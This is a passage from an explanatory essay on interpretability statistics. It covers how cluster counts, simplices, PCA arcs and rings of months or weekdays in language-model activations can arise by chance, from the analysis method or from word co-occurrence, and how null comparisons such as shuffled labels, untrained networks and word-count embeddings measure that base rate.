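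Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 directions, and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs on average. Their smaller dictionaries may explain part of the difference, since Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the dictionary grows. Most features reappeared either in nearly all of the other SAEs or in almost none. Removing the unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing the stable ones. Many of the unstable features responded only to fragments of words or to punctuation.

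Weekday features may be among the stable ones. But Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features, taken together, occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, although the SAEs divided it up differently. In such a case, a claim about the region can be well supported even if the number of features in it varies with the seed.

More training data helps, but reconstruction is again a poor guide to how much is enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference SAE's, but only 2% of the features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

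### How often some theory will fit

The analyst sets the number of clusters directly and can often find several numbers in the literature to compare it with. For example, psychologists disagree about how many basic emotions there are, so someone who finds ten clusters of emotion concepts can look for a theory with ten categories.

Suppose an analyst tries every k from 2 to 15 and keeps the one that looks best, and the literature contains taxonomies of six different sizes in this range. Six of the 14 values then match some theory. If the interpretation is false and each k is equally likely to look best, the probability of a match is 6/14, or about 0.43. Even if a true interpretation guaranteed a match, the likelihood ratio would be only about 2.3. A match would then raise a prior probability of 0.2, as in the weekday example, to only 0.37.

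Accepting near matches weakens the evidence further. If the taxonomies have 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 and 12 categories and the analyst accepts a difference of one, every k from 2 to 13 matches at least one of them. Those are 12 of the 14 possible values, so the likelihood ratio drops to at most 1.2. If the analyst had named one theory beforehand and required an exact match, the probability of a match by chance would be 1/14. The likelihood ratio could then be as high as 14, and the posterior probability as high as 0.78.

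These figures assume that every k is equally likely. But analysts may prefer a small number of clusters, and theorists may prefer small taxonomies, because both are easier to describe. A shared preference would make accidental matches more common than calculated.

### Making a count informative

A count can be evidence if the analyst lets a rule choose it and fixes the rule in advance. One popular rule is the gap statistic. It starts from W(k), the total spread of the points within their clusters when there are k of them. W(k) tends to fall as k rises, even in random data, so a low value means little by itself. The gap statistic compares it with the average for reference data that have no clusters:

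Gap(k) = average of log W(k) in the reference data − log W(k) in the real data

*A Data-Driven Approach to Estimating the Number of Clusters in Hierarchical Clustering* (2016) describes the rule as choosing the smallest k for which Gap(k) is at least Gap(k+1) minus the standard error of Gap(k+1). The analyst stops adding clusters when one more brings no clear improvement over the reference data.

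The gap statistic leaves several choices to the researcher. *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function* (2011) mentions earlier reports that the statistic tends to find too many clusters, and a suggestion to draw the reference data from a normal distribution instead of a uniform one. The result also depends on the clustering method. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) applied the gap statistic to one set of GPT-2 data with four combinations of methods and got 6, 7, 7 and 12 clusters. The data contained six kinds of prompt, so someone who had tried all four combinations and reported only the first would have had an exact match. The researchers also searched only from 2 to 20 clusters, so they could not have found a single group.

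The analyst should therefore write down the range, the clustering method, the reference data and the theory to be tested, and then run the whole procedure on data without the claimed groups, such as random points with the same overall spread and correlations as the activations. If the procedure returns seven clusters in 40 of 100 such runs, finding seven in the network is hardly surprising. If it returns seven in 3 of 100, and would do so with probability 0.6 if the groups were real, the likelihood ratio is 20. This comparison tests whether chance or the method could explain the result, but it doesn't rule out groups that come from the training text.

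The groups should also have the same members when the analyst changes the seed or leaves out part of the data. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures this. It considers every pair of items and asks whether two groupings agree about it, either by putting both items in the same cluster or by putting them in different ones. If R is the share of pairs on which the groupings agree, and E is the share to expect from random groupings with the same cluster sizes, then:

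ARI = (R − E) / (1 − E)

Identical groupings have an ARI of 1, and unrelated ones have an ARI of about 0. The adjustment for chance is necessary because most pairs of items are in different clusters in both groupings, which counts as agreement. With seven clusters of equal size, two unrelated groupings agree on about 76% of pairs.

Two clustering runs can have an ARI well above 0 even when the data has no real clusters. Suppose points lie evenly around a circle, and each run cuts the circle into seven equal arcs from a random starting point. The average ARI between two runs is 11/18, or about 0.61, because neighbouring points usually stay together. The useful comparison is again with the ARI that the same procedure gives on data without clusters.

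An analyst can also use the ARI to compare clusters with known categories. Rai and colleagues' experiments show why this is more informative than comparing the number of clusters with the number of categories. The researchers studied circuits, small parts of a network that can perform a task largely by themselves. For each prompt, they estimated which connections in the network mattered, then clustered prompts that relied on similar connections. They did not tell the clustering algorithm which task each prompt belonged to.

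Half of the GPT-2 prompts required the model to work out who had received something, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The other half required it to continue a repeated sequence. K-means with the gap statistic produced seven clusters, each containing prompts from only one task. Circuits derived from the sequence clusters reproduced the model's behaviour on sequence prompts but almost never on the others, and the reverse was true of circuits derived from the other clusters. Circuits derived from random groups of prompts, matched in size to the clusters, worked on both tasks. The clusters therefore reflected a difference between the tasks, even though there were seven clusters and only two tasks.

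An ARI between these clusters and the tasks would understate the agreement, because it also penalises splitting a task across clusters. If the three sequence clusters were the same size as each other, and so were the four others, the ARI would be only about 0.29. An analyst who wants to know whether clusters mix categories should therefore also report how many clusters contain only one category.

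The results were much weaker when Rai and colleagues looked for differences within a task. For mixtures of two or three variants, the gap statistic typically returned ten clusters, so they set k by hand to the number of variants. In seven of the 136 pairs of variants, neither variant's circuit worked on the other. Clustering largely separated the variants in all seven. The cluster circuits showed a clear division in four of the seven, compared with two for random groups. For the remaining 129 pairs, the cluster circuits were not consistently more structured than the random ones.

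Two examples from the language model Qwen2.5-7B each had two prompt variants and two clusters. In the first, the prompts used either people's names or single letters, and the clusters separated them perfectly, which gives an ARI of 1. In the second, the prompts listed the contents of boxes, separated by either commas or full stops. Each cluster contained equal numbers of both variants, so the ARI is about 0.

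## Shapes that appear without the claimed mechanism

Some shapes are common for reasons that have nothing to do with the interpretation they seem to support. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any set of concepts forms triangles, tetrahedra and right angles. PCA turns data that change gradually into arcs and waves, and the statistics of ordinary text are enough to arrange words in circles, trees and maps. A match in shape can still look like much stronger evidence than a match in number, because no setting makes an analysis return a circle in the way that setting k to 7 makes k-means return seven clusters.

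### Simplices and right angles in high dimensions

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) reported two shapes in Gemma-2B, an early open model from Google. Categories such as mammal, bird and fish form a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four, and so on. The step from a general concept to a more specific one, such as from animal to mammal, is at right angles to the general concept.

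The shapes are in the last part of the model. To predict the next token, a language model compares its final activation, λ(x), with a fixed vector γ(y), called the unembedding, for every token y in its vocabulary. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), so tokens whose unembeddings point in the same direction as the activation are the most likely. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 unembeddings, each with 2,048 entries.

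Park and colleagues first "whiten" these vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

The method subtracts the average unembedding, then stretches and shrinks the space until the vocabulary varies equally in all directions. The model's predictions stay the same if the activations undergo a matching transformation. The method is meant to put concepts that can vary independently, such as a person's sex and the language of the text, at right angles.

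Next they take word lists from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, and estimate a vector for each category with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This gives 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. The vector for "animal" should have the same dot product with every animal word and a dot product near zero with all other words.

The right angles follow from what such a vector is supposed to do. Adding the animal vector to an activation should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between mammals and birds, so it has to be at right angles to the difference between the mammal and bird vectors. By similar reasoning:

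v(animal) · (v(mammal) − v(animal)) = 0

The mammal vector is then the animal vector plus something perpendicular to it. For the noun categories in Gemma-2B, the cosine similarity between the parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors was close to zero. The simplices follow from a requirement that the model can make one category more likely without changing the odds between the others. This would be impossible if three categories lay on a straight line, so they have to form a triangle.

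Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) objected in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that both results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. They repeated the analysis with categories of unrelated words, such as a list beginning with toaster, penguin, jelly and cactus in an earlier version of the critique, *The geometry of feelings and nonsense*. These categories also formed simplices and right angles, and the animal categories still did when they replaced Gemma's unembeddings with random ones, like those of an untrained network.

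The objection is clearly right about the simplices. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and any four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane. Random points in 2,048 dimensions are almost never arranged in these ways, so a simplex has a probability of about 1 whether or not the categories mean anything, and the likelihood ratio is 1. Even when a plot shows each category's words gathered at one corner, this may only be because the vectors were fitted to those words. With 100 words and 2,048 dimensions, there is nearly always a direction along which all 100 have exactly the same value. In a reply to the critics, Park describes the paper's contribution as a definition that gives concept vectors a length, from which the simplices follow.

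The right angles take a little more work. The critics imagine a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, whose vectors have length 1 and are all perpendicular to each other. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes", and they call a by itself a "lant". If the vector for a category is the average of its tokens' vectors, then:

v(blegg) · v(lant) = ⅓(a + b + c) · a = ⅓

v(blegg) · v(blegg) = ⅑(a·a + b·b + c·c) = ⅓

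The two products are equal, so v(blegg) is perpendicular to v(lant) − v(blegg), even though the categories are arbitrary. The critics used sums instead of averages, which would make the difference between the products 1 − 3 = −2, so this step fails as they wrote it. But averages are closer to what Park and colleagues estimate.

Gemma-2B has many more tokens than dimensions, so no transformation can make all its unembeddings exactly perpendicular, but random directions are usually close to perpendicular. The cosine similarity of two random directions in n dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n. In Gemma-2B, n = 2,048, so the standard deviation is 0.022 and about 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.044 and 0.044. We would therefore expect the vectors for two unrelated concepts to be nearly perpendicular.

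### What survives of the right angles

Park agreed that the first version of the paper didn't have enough baselines. The published version has several, and some rule out much more than others.

One baseline replaces each category's parent with a random category. The cosine between the random parent and the child's difference from it is far from zero, and Park and colleagues conclude that the right angles are not just a by-product of high dimension. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that this contrast is nearly automatic. If a child vector c and a random vector r are unrelated, c·r is about 0, so (c − r)·r is about −r·r, which can't be zero. If c and r have equal length, the cosine is about −1/√2, or −0.71. The baseline is far from zero because unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, which was the critics' point. The contrast does show that child and parent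 vectors are related, but they would be anyway, because the parent's word list includes the child's.

Another baseline keeps the word lists but shuffles the unembeddings among the words. The "mammal" list then holds arbitrary vectors, all of which are also on the "animal" list, and the right angles remain. An appendix to the paper derives this result with averages, much as in the blegg example, so both sides agree that when the word lists are complete, right angles show only that one list contains the other.

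In the most informative baseline, Park and colleagues estimated each vector from a separate random 70% of the category's words, so the child's sample was no longer contained in the parent's. With shuffled unembeddings, the cosine moved to around −0.2, close to the −0.24 that the arithmetic of averages predicts for a parent with twice as many words as the child. With the real unembeddings, the cosine stayed close to zero, probably because animal words share a component, which gives two large samples of them similar averages even if they contain different words.

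Words left out of the estimate give more direct evidence of such a common component. Park and colleagues fitted each vector to 70% of the category's words and projected the other 30% onto it, scaled so that members of the category should score 1 and other words 0. The left-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. After shuffling, the left-out words also scored close to 0. The nonsense categories should fail this test too, because knowing that a list contains "toaster" and "penguin" doesn't help predict its other words.

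The critics also presented sadness and joy as perpendicular, and argued that opposites should point in opposite directions in a sensible geometry. Park replied that their plot didn't include a vector for joy. When Park estimated both vectors from the critics' word lists, the cosine between them was 0.22, ten standard deviations above the zero expected for random directions. The two vectors are therefore somewhat similar, rather than perpendicular or opposite.

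The right angles depend on whitening. When Park and colleagues only subtracted the average and otherwise kept the original coordinates, the cosines were not close to zero. Whitening leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so those predictions give no basis for choosing the coordinates in which to measure angles. The paper's intervention also adds less evidence than it seems to, because it measures much the same geometry again. Adding the direction from plant to animal changed the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, and those of reptiles over mammals by only −0.06. But at this last step of the model, the change in log-odds is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two unembeddings, whatever the input was.

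The result may also hold only for lists of single words. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, computed vectors for mathematical structures from a model's activations on texts about them, and applied Park and colleagues' estimator. The right angles did not appear for these concepts. Most of the concepts have names that are several tokens long, and their vectors come from whole texts instead of word lists.

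The words in a WordNet category still share a direction in Gemma's unembeddings, and narrower categories add something to the direction of the broader one. Neither chance nor high dimension explains this structure, but it could come from the training text.

### Arcs and waves from PCA

PCA can produce a striking curve from data that contain no concepts at all. Take a random walk, which starts at some point in a space with thousands of dimensions and repeatedly adds a random step. In 2018, Joseph Antognini and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein worked out what PCA does to a long walk of this kind. If t runs from 0 at the start of the walk to 1 at the end, the position along component k is proportional to:

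cos(πkt) / k

Component k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third.

The walk moves steadily from one side to the other along the first component, so it looks directed. It reverses halfway along the second component and returns to where it started. Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, because cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1, and plotting the third against the first gives an S-shaped curve. These are Lissajous curves, in which each coordinate is a wave with its own frequency.

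PCA of a high-dimensional random walk produces waves because the random steps are almost perpendicular to each other. The squared distance between two points on the walk is therefore nearly proportional to the number of steps between them. PCA depends only on these distances, and a slow wave accounts for more of the variance than any other single component could.

Each layer of a neural network adds something to a token's activation, so the activation's path through the network resembles a walk with one step per layer. Suppose an analyst plots this path and finds one component that grows with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers. A random walk of the same length would give a similar picture, so the peak alone doesn't show that the middle layers do some special kind of processing. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein considered a related case, plots of how a network's weights change during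 training.

PCA can also produce waves from data that are not a random walk. The neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn showed in 2023 that it does so with any smooth data, meaning that neighbouring measurements tend to be similar. It also does so when a single pattern occurs a little earlier in some recordings than in others. Shinn calls these waves "phantom oscillations" because they can appear when none of the recordings oscillates. Ordinary cross-validation is a good defence against overfitting, but it doesn't detect this artefact. A wave found in one half of the data will also appear in the other half, since both are smooth.

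A process with a real turning point in the middle can produce much the same arc, so not every arc should be dismissed. As a rough check, if the shares of variance are close to 61%, 15% and 7%, the plot gives no reason to suspect anything beyond drift. A better check is to look for the supposed turning point with a measurement that doesn't involve PCA, such as how well the model could predict the next token from each layer.

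PCA isn't given the order of the days, so the ring of weekdays is not an artefact of this kind. PCA draws the ring only if neighbouring days already have similar activations. When they do, and Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, we should expect a smooth ring in the leading components. If the sequence had two separate ends, PCA would tend to draw an arc. The calendar order is therefore a finding about the activations, and the roundness of the curve adds little to that finding.

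### How text puts the months in a circle

That leaves the question of why neighbouring days or months should have similar activations. For the months, Karkada and colleagues derive the answer from how often words occur near each other. Let P_ij be the probability of finding words i and j close together, and P_i and P_j their separate frequencies. The strength of their association is:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)]

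M_ij is positive if words i and j occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative if less often. Simple word embedding models such as word2vec learn a vector for each word so that the dot product of the vectors for i and j approximates M_ij. The table of all the M_ij therefore determines the geometry of the vectors.

Suppose the association between two months depends only on the interval between them. January and February then have the same association as November and December, and January and April the same as October and January. Let C(d) be the association between months d apart, counting the shorter way round the year.

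Next, give each month m the value cos(2πm/12), so that the values rise and fall once a year. Multiplying these values by the table replaces each month's value with a weighted sum of all twelve, where a month d away gets the weight C(d). Months equally far before and after m have the same weight, and as a result the sum simplifies to:

λ cos(2πm/12), where λ = C(0) + 2C(1) cos 30° + 2C(2) cos 60° + … + C(6) cos 180°

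The wave changes in height but keeps its shape, which makes it an eigenvector of the table, with eigenvalue λ. The matching sine wave, sin(2πm/12), is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. PCA of the month vectors finds these eigenvectors, so two of its components are a cosine and a sine of equal height. Points with those coordinates lie on a circle, with consecutive months 30 degrees apart.

Waves that repeat two or more times a year are also eigenvectors. The yearly wave comes first because association falls gradually as the interval grows, and a slow wave fits a gradual change best. If C(d) halved with every additional month, for example, the yearly circle would account for 44% of the variance among the months, and the twice-yearly wave, which adds a saddle-like bend to the circle, for 22%.

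This derivation involves no calculation with dates, and the models it describes are much simpler than a language model. Its assumption also fits real text well. In 17 million words of Wikipedia, Storan and colleagues found that the interval between two months alone explained 87% of the variation in their association, after separating the month May from the verb "may". The median angle between neighbouring months in the resulting embeddings was 31 degrees.

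Karkada and colleagues deleted all the associations between months from a table for 25,000 English words, then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months, excluding the ambiguous May, still formed a circle in the right order, even though the table no longer recorded how they occurred together.

The months still form a circle because they also occur with many other words that depend on the season. "Ski" is more common near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". December and January therefore appear near similar words, which gives them similar vectors even if no sentence mentions both. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

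A small model shows why the effect is so robust. Suppose word i is most common at the time of year t_i, and its frequency at time t is P_i(1 + g(t − t_i)), where g averages zero over the year. If words vary independently apart from the season, averaging over the whole year gives:

P_ij = P_i P_j [1 + K(t_i − t_j)]

K depends only on how far apart the two words' seasons are, so the entire seasonal vocabulary has the same symmetry as the months. The eigenvalue of the yearly wave grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Deleting the associations between the twelve months changes only 144 entries, too few to disturb a wave that many other words contribute to. The limit of 1,000 dimensions also matters, because smaller embeddings keep only the strongest patterns, while embeddings with as many dimensions as there are words could reproduce every entry of the table, including the deleted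 ones.

An analyst might try to rule out the text as the source of the ring by training a network on text in which no sentence names two months. If the ring still appeared, that would not justify concluding that the network needed it for calculating with dates, because in the experiment with the 25,000 words, simple word counts still gave the ring under much the same conditions.

### Maps, trees, chords and stars

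The same reasoning applies to sequences with two ends, such as historical years, except that the waves no longer join up. Karkada and colleagues found that the embeddings of years lie on Lissajous curves like those of a random walk. In both cases similarity falls with distance along a line, but the distances between years come from the text and reflect something true about history.

Karkada and colleagues calculated the components that would result if the association between two US states depended only on the distance between them on a two-dimensional map. The leading components vary slowly across the country, and those of word embeddings and language models look similar. A linear probe can recover latitude and longitude by combining a few of these components, and it becomes more accurate as it uses more of them. The probe's success is therefore not evidence that the network has a procedure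 for using a map.

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) apply the argument to WordNet, and so to the right angles in Gemma-2B. Words closer together in the hierarchy co-occur more often. For example, "tree" is more strongly associated with "plant" than with "organism". In the formula they fitted for a small hierarchy of organisms, each additional step reduces the association by about 71%. They prove that if association falls in this way, the leading components separate the broad branches of the hierarchy first, then the finer ones. In their example, one component separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Both word2vec embeddings and Gemma's unembeddings fitted this prediction far better than they did with shuffled labels.

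Nava and Wyart then calculated the same cosine as Park and colleagues, but for vectors derived only from the fitted formula. The child vector minus the parent vector was again nearly perpendicular to the parent. The right angles that remained after the word lists were split may therefore reflect real relationships between word meanings, even if the network has no mechanism specific to hierarchies. The proof covers embeddings like those of word2vec. It has also been observed to describe Gemma, but nobody has yet derived this from how transformers learn.

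Storan and colleagues generalise the result for months to other symmetries. A symmetry here is a set of ways to exchange words that leave the table of associations unchanged, such as moving every month forward by one. They prove that when the table has such a symmetry, the embeddings consist of wave patterns determined by the symmetry, and the text determines only how strong each pattern is.

Their musical example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The symmetry consists of transposition, which shifts all chords by the same interval, and inversion, which exchanges major and minor chords. This symmetry explained 82% of the variation in the chords' associations, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much. The theory predicts two interlocking circles, one for major and one for minor chords, in the order of the circle of fifths. The chords'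 positions in the embeddings matched this prediction with an average cosine of 0.98. In ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, the average cosine was 0.91.

The evidence about stars is more mixed. Other researchers had found that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. In the activations of the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large 2, Storan and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.92 between these positions and the true ones, compared with 0.12 after shuffling the objects. The theory also predicts finer wave patterns on the sphere, which appeared in the expected order in five of the seven models examined.

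Embeddings computed from four old astronomy guides, to test whether text could be the source, gave a cosine of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. But the four were chosen from 24 books because the associations in them correlated with true distances in the sky, which is close to what the test was meant to show. General Wikipedia text, with 130 times as many words, had practically no such correlation. There is a reasonable motive for the selection, since observing guides go through the sky region by region and many other astronomy books do not. In a simulation, 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would have matched the accuracy of Mistral Large 2, and a large model may well have been trained on that much. Text is therefore a plausible source of the sphere of stars, but the evidence is weaker than for the months, where text is close to a demonstrated source.

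### Asking which source would have produced the shape

Gangloff's study of mathematics shows how to separate what a network has learned from what word counts already provide. It covers 201 concepts and uses a graph in which one structure points to another if every instance of the first is also an instance of the second (every tree is a graph, for example). The distances between concept vectors reflected the distances in this graph, but vectors computed from the words of the same texts reflected them at least as well. Once Gangloff removed the part of the concept vectors that word statistics could explain, the remainder showed no trace of the graph distances. Without these checks, an analyst could easily have presented the match as evidence that the model had learned the structure of mathematics.

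The result was different for the direction of the arrows. Word counts that ignore order can't distinguish "every tree is a graph" from "every graph is a tree", so a probe trained on word statistics failed to tell whether an object was an instance of a structure. A probe trained on the model's activations succeeded. The activations therefore contain information about mathematics that these word statistics lack, although only an intervention could show that the model uses it.

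High dimension, the method and the training text can each produce a shape without the claimed mechanism. An analyst can test for these by running the same analysis on random vectors, on a random walk of the same length, and on embeddings computed from word counts alone. Random vectors would have produced the simplices, a random walk would have produced the arc across the layers, and only the word counts would have put the months in order.

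## Measuring how often the match would occur anyway

A null comparison runs the same analysis on data known to lack the claimed mechanism, such as random vectors, a random walk or word counts. It estimates the base rate of a match, which is how often the analysis would return an equally good match if the interpretation were false. Each null comparison imitates one rival explanation, so it supplies only one of the terms that make up P(M | not-I).

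### The procedure

The analyst first turns the match into a score, such as the correlation between distances in the activations and distances on the calendar. The analyst then builds a version of the data or the network without the claimed structure, runs the whole analysis on it, including any searching, and records the score. If the analyst looked at 20 plots of the real network and kept the best, every null run should also keep the best of 20.

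The analyst repeats this B times with new random draws. If b of the null scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is:

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on the statistics of interpretability research, recommends this test for probes, feature-finding methods and causal analyses. The 1s count the real result as one of the draws. If the real network were no different from the null versions, its score would rank first among the B + 1 scores with probability 1/(B + 1). This is also the smallest p-value the test can give, which is 0.048 for 20 null runs and 0.0099 for 100.

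A likelihood ratio requires the base rate itself, which the analyst can estimate as b/B. If none of 100 null runs produces the match, this estimate is zero, but the true base rate could still be 3%, since a 3% event fails to occur in 100 attempts about one time in 20. If the interpretation would produce the match with probability 0.8, a cautious analyst would therefore claim a likelihood ratio of about 27 (0.8/0.03) for the interpretation over this rival, rather than the infinite ratio implied by a base rate of zero.

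### Shuffled labels

The easiest null comparison keeps the activations and reassigns their labels at random. David and Fomin (2026) used it in *Context Is King*, in an experiment on invented calendars. They told language models that the days of the week now came in a new order, beginning, for example, with Wednesday and Monday. They then averaged the activations for each day, taken just before the model answered a question, and used a rank correlation to compare the distances between the seven averages with the distances between the days in the new order. In Gemma-31B, a large open model from Google, the correlation was 0.87 for the new order and −0.03 for the ordinary one, averaged over ten scrambled orders.

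For each scrambled order, David and Fomin shuffled the names of the days among the seven averages 2,000 times. The shuffling did not move the averages, so the shuffled data had the same lengths and angles as the real data. This matters because activations in a language model tend to point in roughly the same direction. Before the researchers subtracted this common part, neighbours had an average cosine similarity of 0.986 in the new order and 0.979 in the ordinary calendar, so the high similarity alone was not strong evidence for the new order.

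The real scores beat almost all the shuffled ones, but the p-values for the days were not very small, at most 0.005 in Gemma-31B and 0.008 in Alibaba's Qwen-27B. For the twelve months, none of the 2,000 shuffles reached the real score.

The difference comes from the number of items. Seven days have only 360 circular orders, so about one shuffle in 360 will match the score of even a perfect ring, and more shuffles can't bring the p-value much below 0.0028. A few other orders score equally well, because two days on a ring of seven can only be one, two or three steps apart. Twelve months have almost 20 million circular orders, so the number of shuffles limits the p-value instead.

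This limit causes trouble when an analyst tests many layers, such as all 60 in Gemma-31B. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one for multiple tests, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0008 for 60 layers. Even a perfect ring of weekdays cannot pass that threshold. The analyst can avoid the problem by choosing the layer in advance, or by applying each shuffle to all 60 layers and comparing the best real score with the best score from each shuffle. The second method makes only one test, so a perfect ring can still reach a p-value near 0.0028. David and Fomin read every model three-quarters of the way through its layers.

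They also got around the limit by repeating the experiment with new orders. They drew the ten orders at random, so if the stated order had no effect on the activations, the probability that all ten would reach a p-value of 0.008 or less would be at most 0.008¹⁰, or about 10⁻²¹. The training text isn't a plausible source of the match either, since it can't have contained orders that the researchers had just made up. They also found rings and trees when they imposed these structures on unrelated nouns such as "apple", "river" and "chair". But the effect depends on the model. In Qwen-9B, the ordinary order of the days still fitted better than the new one (0.44 against 0.10).

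The shuffle test is much less informative for the ordinary ring of weekdays, because a ring that came entirely from word counts would pass it just as easily.

### Made-up categories

A made-up category is a list of unrelated words with as many members as the real category. Ideally, its words are also similar in frequency and length to the real ones. The analyst runs the same analysis on both lists. This comparison showed that the simplices in Gemma-2B were uninformative, because lists of unrelated words formed them too. If the real category gives a clearly better match, its words have something in common inside the network, although that may come from the training text.

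*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of methods for locating concepts in activations, includes a list of random nouns alongside real concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years). Most of the methods fit a low-dimensional region to the activations just before words for the concept. The researchers then draw random points from this region and blend them into the model's activations while it responds to an unrelated request. Another language model rates whether the response mentions the concept, how varied the mentions are, how fluent the text is and whether it still fulfils the request. The overall score runs from 0 to 2.

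If the methods find real structure, the random nouns should score poorly, and their score should improve as the region gets more dimensions, since unrelated words should take more dimensions to capture. Both held in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.1-8B. But in the much larger Gemma-3-27B, some of the real concepts scored below the random nouns, as they did under some methods in Qwen-3.5-4B.

Appapogu and colleagues suggest that these concepts may have shapes the tested methods can't capture, or that the methods failed to find the structure. The control list of common words, such as "king", "rain" and "bread", may also have been too easy, and two of its words, "bus" and "train", are also on the list of vehicles. Whatever the reason, an analyst who looked only at the score for a real concept would not have known that a list of random nouns could do better.

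### Untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis at the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested many small volumes of the brain separately without correcting for multiple tests, so some passed by chance.

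The equivalent for interpretability is a network with the real network's architecture but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a demonstration with BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers gave a randomised BERT 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Some of the principal components correlated with the labels at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted the labels better than chance.

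The researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple tests, and they don't expect the correlations to remain significant after a correction. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on searching many components. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a word like "terrible" produces a consistent pattern that a probe can learn to recognise.

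They then ran the formal test with 1,000 sentences and 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes on the trained network did far better than guessing at every layer, but they weren't significantly better than probes on the randomised copies at any layer. The gap between the trained and randomised networks widened in the later layers. The accuracy of these probes is therefore poor evidence that BERT learned about sentiment during training, even though it would have looked impressive compared with guessing alone. The result doesn't rule out that BERT learned something about sentiment.

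When the researchers probed for parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained network beat the randomised copies. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already present in the words themselves and remains after random layers process them. The trained network's margin over the randomised copies is therefore more informative than its accuracy.

If a match is much better in the trained network than in a randomised one, training contributed to it. But a ring of months that came from word counts would also pass this comparison, because a randomised network has learned nothing from text.

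The researcher can also randomise only some of the layers, or rotate the activations randomly. A rotation leaves all distances and angles unchanged, so a ring or a set of clusters would survive it. But it mixes the values of individual neurons, which makes it useful for testing claims about them.

### Static embeddings and partly trained checkpoints

The analyst can repeat the analysis on static embeddings, which give each word or token the same vector in every context. Using embeddings computed from word counts, like those that reproduced the circle of months, shows whether the text alone could have produced the match. Using the network's own input embeddings, the vectors it starts with for each token, shows whether the later layers added anything.

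*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this to an earlier finding that probes can read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. In the small model Pythia-160M, a linear probe on the input embeddings already explained about 45% of the variation in location. When the researchers kept these embeddings but randomised all later layers, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better, though by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

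The researchers conclude that the model learns to represent space beyond what is in its embeddings. The result supports this, but much of the original finding came from the embeddings, so the later layers account for only the rest. Part of the rest might arise simply because a name such as "San Francisco" has several tokens, and a network that combines them will locate the city better than a probe that sees only an average of their separate vectors.

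Later layers seem to matter more in the benchmark by Appapogu and colleagues. In Llama-3.1-8B, regions based on the input embeddings scored 0.43 on average, compared with 1.23 for the best method that used a later layer. The model's representations of these concepts therefore include something that the individual words do not supply.

The analyst can run the same analysis on a series of partly trained checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, and compare the results with the network's performance on the relevant task. If the ring of weekdays is complete long before the network can answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, the ring alone is not enough for the calculation, though the network may start using it later. If the ring and the ability appear together, the interpretation becomes only somewhat more plausible, because a network learns many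 things at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends checkpoints as a null comparison but doesn't report an experiment with them.

### Do different networks converge on one representation?

Null comparisons have changed the interpretation of a prominent claim about similarities between networks. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks develop increasingly similar representations as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Part of the evidence was that similarity scores rise with model size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some of these scores would rise with size even if the models had nothing in common.

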